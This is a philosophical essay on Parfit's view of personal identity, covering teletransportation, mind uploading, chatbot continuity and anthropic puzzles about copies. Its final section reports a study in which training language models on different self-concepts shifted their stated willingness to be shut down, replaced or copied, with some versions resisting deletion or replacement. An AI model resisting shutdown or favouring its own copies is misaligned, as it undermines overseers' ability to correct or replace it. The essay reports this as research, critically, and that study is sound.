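People who have taken such a pill do not usually think that they are about to die. So it seems that it need not be terrible if your latest experiences leave no trace in the person who wakes up. But the dying man's life, unlike the pill-taker's, overlaps with someone else's. To address the overlap, Parfit turned to his Physics Exam case, in which he has two streams of consciousness and in each is unaware of what he is thinking in the other. The man on Earth is similarly unaware of the Replica's thoughts. Parfit suggested that the man can say, if it helps, that he now has two streams of consciousness, one on Earth and one on Mars.

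In both comparisons, however, the person keeps his brain, and an opponent can say that this is why neither case is alarming. The pill-taker, for example, expects to wake up with his own brain. Parfit would have to reply that the cause doesn't matter, which his opponent denies. The comparisons show that lost memories and overlapping streams of thought need not be disastrous, but they give no independent reason to accept a new brain.

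The length of the overlap matters too. Parfit agreed that if the Replica had been created forty years ago and had lived his own life since, having him would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as survival. He also thought, as Robert Nozick did, that an overlap of only ten minutes can hardly matter. The dying man has a few days, which is much closer to ten minutes, and most of his memories and plans will still match the Replica's at the end. But those days may be unusually important. If he makes peace with an estranged brother, the Replica won't know unless somebody tells him.

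Parfit admitted that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. Before pressing the button, the traveller can look forward to forty years on Mars. Afterwards, he has to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward into the Replica's life. Parfit thought it unsurprising that people find this difficult, so he didn't count the difficulty as an argument against his view. That is fair, since nobody has ever had to do it. But the dying man also fears his heart attack, and redirecting his concern won't change the fact that he will feel it and the Replica will not.

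### Does ordinary concern need a deep fact?

Parfit's reasoning about causes depends on a general principle, which Parfit set out in 1995:

1. The fact that someone is the same person over time consists in nothing more than certain other facts.
2. When a fact consists in nothing more than others, it has no rational or moral importance of its own, and only those others can have any.
3. So identity cannot be what matters. What matters must be one or more of the facts in which it consists.

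Mark Johnston, whom Hidalgo (2024) calls Parfit's "most influential and incisive critic", rejected the second step, which he named the Argument from Below. He answered it with an Argument from Above, which holds that even if the lower-level facts don't matter in themselves, they may matter because of what they make up. For example, if it matters that I will be alive tomorrow, it matters that my brain will go on working, since that is part of what being alive consists in.

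Johnston also denied that our concern for ourselves was ever based on a belief in souls or any other deep further fact. He thought this concern was a basic part of human life that remains justified when we learn there are no such facts. He also thought strange cases don't overturn it. *Johnston on Fission* (Garrett 2004) describes him as presenting fission as a paradox. We might reasonably extend our concern to both Lefty and Righty without concluding that identity is unimportant in ordinary life, where nobody divides.

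To show why he preferred his own argument, Parfit described patients who will never regain consciousness but whose hearts still beat. He thought that to decide whether it is good for them to be alive, we should ask whether it is good, in itself, that their hearts and other organs still function. If it isn't, it can't become good just because the word "alive" still applies. Thinking otherwise would treat language as more important than reality.

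Johnston objected that, if physicalism is true, this way of arguing would imply that nothing matters. Every fact would just consist in facts about fundamental particles, and no fact about particles matters in itself.

Parfit replied that he had a closer relation in mind. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and you know what "copse" means, you can work out that there is a copse on the hill, which is only a new way of describing the trees. He thought facts about identity are related to facts about brains and minds in the same way. But someone who knew how every particle in a person's body moved and understood all our concepts could not work out everything important about that person just from this knowledge. The argument therefore applies to copses and to identity, but not to everything made of particles.

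This answers the charge about particles, but it doesn't refute Johnston's view. A friendship consists of jokes, favours, conversations and feelings, many of which hardly matter on their own, but the friendship matters a great deal. Parfit could say that these things matter taken together. But Johnston could then say the same about the facts that make up a person's continued life, including the survival of a brain.

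Parfit also appealed to our reactions to the Physical Spectrum, a range of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of someone's cells with exact duplicates. People are puzzled by the cases in the middle even when they know which cells will be replaced, which suggests that they believe in some further fact. But their puzzlement does not show that their concern for themselves depends on this belief. Similarly, someone who stops believing that God commands kindness may still have good reasons to be kind. Johnston's argument seems stronger than Parfit's on this point.

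But his defence does little to help a traveller deciding whether to press the green button. If ordinary self-concern needs no deep justification, people who grew up with teletransporters and cared about their Replicas as we care about our future selves would not need one either.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers whether a teletransporter that uses new matter brings survival or death. Of the nearly 1,600 who answered, 35 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 40 per cent towards death, while the rest gave other answers. The question was only about survival, so someone who answered "death" could still agree with Parfit that identity is not what matters and be willing to take the trip.

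### Uploading a mind

To upload a mind, engineers would have to record a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. If they destroy the brain, uploading is like Simple Teletransportation. If they leave it intact, the original person is in the same position as the man on Earth, though he may have longer to live.

In the same survey, about 1,000 philosophers answered a question about whether a person would survive having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Just over a quarter chose survival, and 54 per cent chose death. One possible reason for being more pessimistic about this than about teletransportation is that Parfit's Replica has a normal human brain, whereas it is an open question whether a computer model would be conscious. If it were not, no one would have the memories, and even the widest version of Relation R would not help. Someone can therefore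 accept teletransportation and still refuse to upload.

Many people find it less frightening to imagine surgeons replacing the brain a little at a time. Parfit tested this attitude with two ways of treating a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. In one treatment, surgeons perform a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain with healthy copies of those parts. In the other, they remove all the old parts before putting in any of the copies. Either way, the patient ends up with a brain made of the same new cells, but the old brain continues to exist through the hundred operations and ceases to exist in the single replacement. Anyone who thinks that survival requires the same brain must therefore say that whether the patient survives depends on the order in which the surgeons work. Parfit didn't think that the order could matter so much.

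If the new parts were electronic, the same reasoning would apply to uploading, and gradual replacement would be no better than scan-and-copy so long as the final result was the same. Going slowly might still be safer, because a patient who noticed something going wrong could ask the surgeons to stop, but that doesn't show that the result of a successful scan would be any worse.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that a new person replaces him at every moment. In *What counts as death?*, he says that because his future selves share his personality, relationships and projects, he cares about them much as he cares about friends and loved ones. If someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting, and he says "It'd be chill." He grants that many people would find constant replacement horrifying, but suggests that they try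 believing it for a week and expects that they would soon feel and act normally.

Karnofsky calls his view, on which a person lasts only a moment, the same basic idea as Parfit's. But Parfit thought that ordinary people live for many years, and that this fact is less deep than it seems. Karnofsky's view also explains some kinds of concern better than others. Parfit distinguished derivative concern, such as wanting to stay alive to finish a project, from direct concern, such as dreading one's own pain. Projects and relationships account well for derivative concern, but they don't explain why I dread tomorrow's visit to the dentist in a way that I don't dread a friend's. Parfit suspected that this special dread has no good basis, but he admitted that he would not look forward to his Replica's life as he looked forward to his own.

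### Is there one chatbot in a conversation?

People who talk to a chatbot for an evening often feel that a single friend or assistant is there throughout. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the persisting interlocutor illusion. A company may process one reply in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, and no single running system lasts through the conversation. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Even if each doctor gave the next a full transcript, they would not all be the same doctor.

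David Chalmers instead identifies the interlocutor with a thread, a series of separate runs that each pass the conversation so far to the next. He points out that an online shopping cart is real and contains what you put in it, even though many computers may maintain it.

A reply to Birch on the forum LessWrong argues that Relation R, with any cause, could hold along such a thread. Doctors have different brains and pasts, and the notes are only a small part of what shapes their thinking. But each data centre runs the same model, and the conversation is all it has to go on. For a fair comparison, each new doctor would need exactly the same brain and past experiences as the one before. These doctors would be much like a series of Replicas, which Parfit thought could preserve what matters.

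Birch also objects that the model's internal states at one step do little to determine its states at the next, partly because the system picks words at random from those to which the model assigns a high probability. The LessWrong reply gives the example of a man who lists some things he might do, assigns each a probability, and chooses by a random draw. If he goes for a walk as a result, he is no less continuous with the man who wrote the list. This seems right, since Relation R does not require one mental state to determine the next.

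But Relation R holds between mental states, and philosophers disagree about whether chatbots have any. The reply allows for this by speaking of "quasi-psychological" links, which need only work like mental ones. It also treats Relation R as enough for a single interlocutor to persist. Parfit said that Relation R with any cause is what matters, but he did not say that it always makes someone the same person. To get identity from Relation R, one would need the wide or widest version of the Psychological Criterion, which also requires that the continuity not branch. Users of many chatbots can make a conversation branch by going back to an earlier message and sending a different one.

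## What should someone who can be copied expect, and which copies should they care about?

If Parfit is right, someone doesn't need to fear being copied the way she fears death. But this leaves open what she should expect when she wakes up, and how she should weigh one copy's good fortune against another's bad luck.

### Waking up as one of many

In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, imagines a conscious computer program that someone pauses, copies and restarts. If one copy will see red and the other green, it seems that the program should expect each colour with probability one half. But then the program could cheat at a lottery by buying a ticket with one chance in a billion of winning and pausing before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies, lets them enjoy the win for ten seconds, and merges them back into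 one. If it loses, a single program wakes up. If every copy counts equally, winning gets a thousand times as much weight as losing, so the program should be almost sure that it will wake up to a win.

Yudkowsky found every solution hard to accept. We could accept that people with spare computing power can use it to influence what they experience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested expecting to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen, but this breaks the rules of probability, since anyone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen. We could say that extra copies add no extra experience, but the trick might still work if each copy saw something slightly different and forgot it before the merger. Or we could deny that you will, in any sense, be yourself in five seconds rather than Britney Spears. Yudkowsky could not believe this, because a selfish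 person could then jump off a cliff without worrying about who would hit the ground.

Parfit did not go as far as this last option, because Relation R connects a person with her later self but not with Britney Spears.

One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether someone who is due to be tortured in an hour should quickly make copies of himself who will be spared. If he made 99 copies and weighted all hundred futures equally, his expected chance of torture would fall to one in a hundred. Parfit's view gives a reason to reject this, because the extra copies don't change his relation to the one who is tortured. He might be glad that 99 others will have a pleasant afternoon, but he has as much reason as before to dread the torture.

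Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, tried to replace questions about expectation with questions about trades. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011), he asked when he would give up a chocolate bar so that a future copy could have two if the lottery ticket won. Before the draw he would refuse, because he cared about the average welfare of his copies, so a trillion happy winners counted for no more than one. After the draw, but before learning the result, he would accept, because nearly all the people who might be in his position are winners. His earlier self would therefore give something up to prevent the later trade. Someone with these preferences can keep losing chocolate for nothing, so Armstrong concluded that his intuitions were wrong. A commenter was less worried and compared the case to amnesia, since people who lose relevant information may make choices that their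 earlier selves would have prevented, even though their values haven't changed.

### The messenger and the lever

Armstrong later argued, in *Duplication versus probability* (2018), that being copied differs from taking a chance. A messenger with an urgent message for his general falls into a deep hole. At the bottom is a lever that will create a duplicate of him outside. He could instead break the lever open and climb out on its wiring, which has a 50 per cent chance of working. (A commenter noticed that he could pull the lever first and rip out the wiring afterwards, so we have to assume that he can only do one.)

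If the messenger cares only about delivering the message, he should pull the lever. His duplicate will certainly deliver it, while the climb has only an even chance of success. But a selfish messenger who wants to get out himself might think the lever gives him an even chance of being the man outside, in which case it would be no better for him than the climb.

Where will the man in the hole end up if he pulls the lever? Armstrong calls this "a question without meaning". Nothing random happens. There is one man in the hole now, and afterwards there will be one man below and one above. Both will remember falling in, wondering where they would end up, and pulling the lever.

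Suppose both men then keep their eyes shut for ten seconds. Each can wonder whether he will see dirt or sky when he opens them. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Adam Elga argues that people in this position should consider each possibility equally likely. In his example, Dr Evil learns that a duplicate of him exists, and should then be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil.

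Armstrong thought there was no real probability even here, because the two men have the same thoughts and evidence, which makes them for all purposes the same agent until they open their eyes. He also asked what would happen if the machine made one copy and then a million more five seconds later. With equal weighting, the probability of being in the hole would fall from a half to about one in a million, although neither of the first two men had noticed anything.

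A commenter accepted this. If someone pays each man for guessing correctly where he is, they should all guess "above". Half of them will be wrong during the first five seconds, but only about one in a million after that. Armstrong agreed that agents need to adjust their behaviour in this way, or others could sell them sets of bets that are bound to lose. His only objection was to calling the numbers the real probabilities of being one man or the other. He and Elga therefore have little to disagree about while the men's eyes are shut, since probabilities are mainly used to decide how to bet. Before the messenger pulls the lever, though, he knows exactly what will happen, so he can't use Elga's principle to work out what to expect.

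Another commenter objected that nobody had claimed copying and chance were exactly the same. They are alike in some ways. If a machine copies you every time you would otherwise have chosen at random, and each copy gets a different option, in the long run most of your copies will have histories that look random. Armstrong answered with the independence axiom, one of the standard assumptions of decision theory. Together with the others, it implies that a gamble is worth the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the lever were an even gamble between a messenger above and a messenger below, it would be worth half a delivered message, but the messenger is right to value it as a whole one.

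On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, and each branch has a "measure" that works just like a probability. Armstrong could not see why the measure would work this way if copying is not a kind of chance, so he became less confident in many-worlds. His critic replied that a split between universes may differ from duplication within one.

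### A coupon for someone who may have a double

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to develop his own approach, which avoids assigning a probability to being one copy or another. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes up, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Halfers say one half, because she knew she would wake up and has learned nothing new. Thirders say one third, because she could be having any of three awakenings that feel the same, and only one of them follows heads.

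In Bostrom's variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads, and two people in identical separate rooms if it lands tails. Armstrong adds an offer to sell each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should each person pay for it?

The answer depends on what she cares about, even if the probability of tails is fixed at one half. Suppose she wants only to raise money for some cause. If the coin landed tails, two people will buy the coupon, so at a price of £x her expected gain is 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x, or 1 − 1.5x. She should pay up to £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares instead about the average welfare of the people created, the second buyer doesn't change the average, and her expected gain is 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x, or 0.5 − x. She should then pay up to £1/2, as a halfer would.

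Selfish people are harder to deal with. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that if the coin lands heads, the machine is equally likely to create either one. Here is what buying the coupon is worth to two kinds of selfish Beauty:

| What happens | Probability | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
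| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The thirder's expected gain is 0.25(−x) + 0.25(0) + 0.5(1 − x), or 0.5 − 0.75x, so she pays up to £2/3. The halfer's expected gain is 0.5(−x) + 0.5(1 − x), or 0.5 − x, so she pays up to £1/2.

The thirder and the halfer disagree only about the world in which Snow White exists alone. The thirder doesn't care what happens there, because she isn't in it. The halfer sees no real difference between existing and having an exact double exist in her place. To make the halfer's view attractive, Armstrong asked whether you would treat a friend differently if you learned that he was a perfect copy and that the original had never existed.

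Parfit's thesis does not support the halfer here. Beauty and Snow White are exactly alike, but neither gets her memories or character from the other. Relation R can have any cause, but it must have one, so it does not hold between them. The halfer goes further than Parfit's thesis by caring about someone merely because that person is like her.

A commenter argued that the halfer is inconsistent. She knows that she is either Beauty or Snow White. If she learns that she is Beauty, she can rule out the world in which Snow White exists alone. That leaves tails twice as likely as heads, so she should pay up to £2/3. The same reasoning applies if she learns that she is Snow White. On this argument, it is inconsistent for her to refuse to pay 55 pence before learning her name, because she knows she will regret refusing whichever name she learns.

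Armstrong answered that this objection mixes two sets of values. The critic's agent averages over the people she might be, like a halfer, but ignores worlds in which she doesn't exist, like a thirder. Armstrong's halfer cares about whoever exists if the coin lands heads, and still cares after she learns her name, so her price stays at £1/2. The critic accepted that his argument applied to only one kind of halfer. Armstrong's halfer is consistent, but she has to give weight to a loss in a world she knows isn't actual, and many people would find that hard to do with their own money.

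### Is self-concern a matter of taste?

Armstrong concluded that it is pointless to ask which of the two Beauties is really selfish. In ordinary life, being selfish means caring about the one person who continues your life. Both Beauties do this, and they differ only in how they extend it to worlds with doubles. He thought every view of personal identity amounts to a set of values, on which you care about exactly the people you count as yourself. He preferred to start with someone's preferences and work out a useful notion of identity from them.

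This approach makes some old puzzles easier. A woman of eighty who has forgotten her childhood does not have to decide whether she is the same person as the girl of eight. The girl can care about the old woman even if the old woman does not care about her, because caring, unlike identity, can be one-sided. The approach also suggests a practical reason to punish Backup, the Replica of a criminal. If criminals care about their Replicas, punishing Replicas will deter crime, whether or not Backup deserves it.

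Parfit would agree that we can decide how to treat our copies without first settling who is identical to whom. But he thought that what we care about could still be open to criticism. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) reproduces a passage in which he imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, for no further reason. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was irrational because it draws an arbitrary line, whereas on Armstrong's approach it is just another set of values.

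Parfit seems right about Tuesdays, but it is harder to say whether either Beauty draws an arbitrary line. In a review of Parfit's book, the philosopher Robert Adams (1989) was persuaded that ultimate aims can be irrational, but thought Parfit gave less help in finding general tests for which ones are. Without such a test, it is hard to show that caring only about people with one's own brain is irrational. Parfit was also more permissive than his Tuesday example suggests, since he thought someone could reasonably conclude from the Reductionist View that she has no reason to be specially concerned about her own future.

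Some ways of extending selfishness to copies may still be better than others. A commenter compared the problem to one facing early humans who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, and then come across a penguin. They may argue about whether to call it a bird, but one answer could be better than the other.

Armstrong found some selfish values better than others by their own standards. Someone who is about to be copied might care about all her future selves but no one else. She wants both copies to do well, so she wants them to cooperate. But if each inherits her selfishness, each will care only about her own future, and they may become rivals. She would do better to become someone whose copies care about each other as much as themselves. This is a good reason to want to change before being copied, but it may not persuade a copy who is already selfish and could gain by cheating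 the other.

### Teaching language models what "I" means

If views of identity are tied to values in this way, changing what an agent counts as itself might change what it protects. Hao and Ho (2026) tested a version of this idea in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They trained several versions of each of five openly available models, using 1,200 short questions and answers per version about what "I" refers to. They taught one version that it was its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and others that they were a single running process (an "instance"), a family of related models, a goal, or a set of preferences. The answers covered what would count as the same self and when it would end. Another AI model checked that none of the answers expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

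Hao and Ho then described a separate deployment with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences, and asked each version whether that deployment was itself. They also asked whether the version would agree to be shut down and replaced by this copy or by an unrelated model, and whether it would approve creating a copy that nobody needed. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Version | Calls the copy "me" | Accepts replacement by the copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an extra copy of itself |
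|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

The answers about "me" are the least surprising, because the training had almost given them directly. The weights version was trained to treat anything with the same weights as itself, wherever it runs, and the instance version was trained to treat a second process as someone else. When the family version answered "no", its reason was typically that both deployments belonged to the same family.

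The training didn't cover agreeing to be replaced, so those answers are more informative. The weights version often resisted a plan to delete its weights everywhere but usually accepted shutdown if an exact copy would continue. In all five models that Hao and Ho trained, the gap between accepting a copy and accepting an unrelated model widened for the weights, goal, preferences and family versions.

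The results on extra copies are weaker. Approval of copying an unrelated model also rose, from zero to between 13 and 29 per cent, so part of the change was greater tolerance of copying in general. Although average approval of self-copying rose, Google's Gemma approved a copy of itself in 69 per cent of trials before training and in no more than 12 per cent afterwards. OpenAI's gpt-oss had refused to answer in 28 of its 32 trials before training, and Hao and Ho counted refusals as disapproval, so some of its apparent shift towards approval may just be greater willingness to answer.

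All of these were forced choices about imagined situations. No model could actually copy itself, so the experiment measured stated preferences, not what a model would do if it had the chance. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once.

The results also cannot show which view of identity is right. Hao and Ho gave the same five models incompatible accounts of what they were, and the models' choices largely followed the account they received. Models told they were their weights accepted a copy as a replacement, while models told they were an instance did not, but neither response is evidence about survival. The experiment does support a link between what a system counts as itself and what it protects. However, the influence ran in the opposite direction from the one Armstrong recommended, because Hao and Ho supplied the identity first and the preferences followed.

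The experiment also doesn't separate Parfit's view from the view that the copy is oneself. A model that agreed with Parfit could say the copy was someone else but still accept it as a replacement and object to an unrelated model. Before training, the models nearly always said the copy was someone else, but on average they accepted an unrelated replacement more often than an exact copy.
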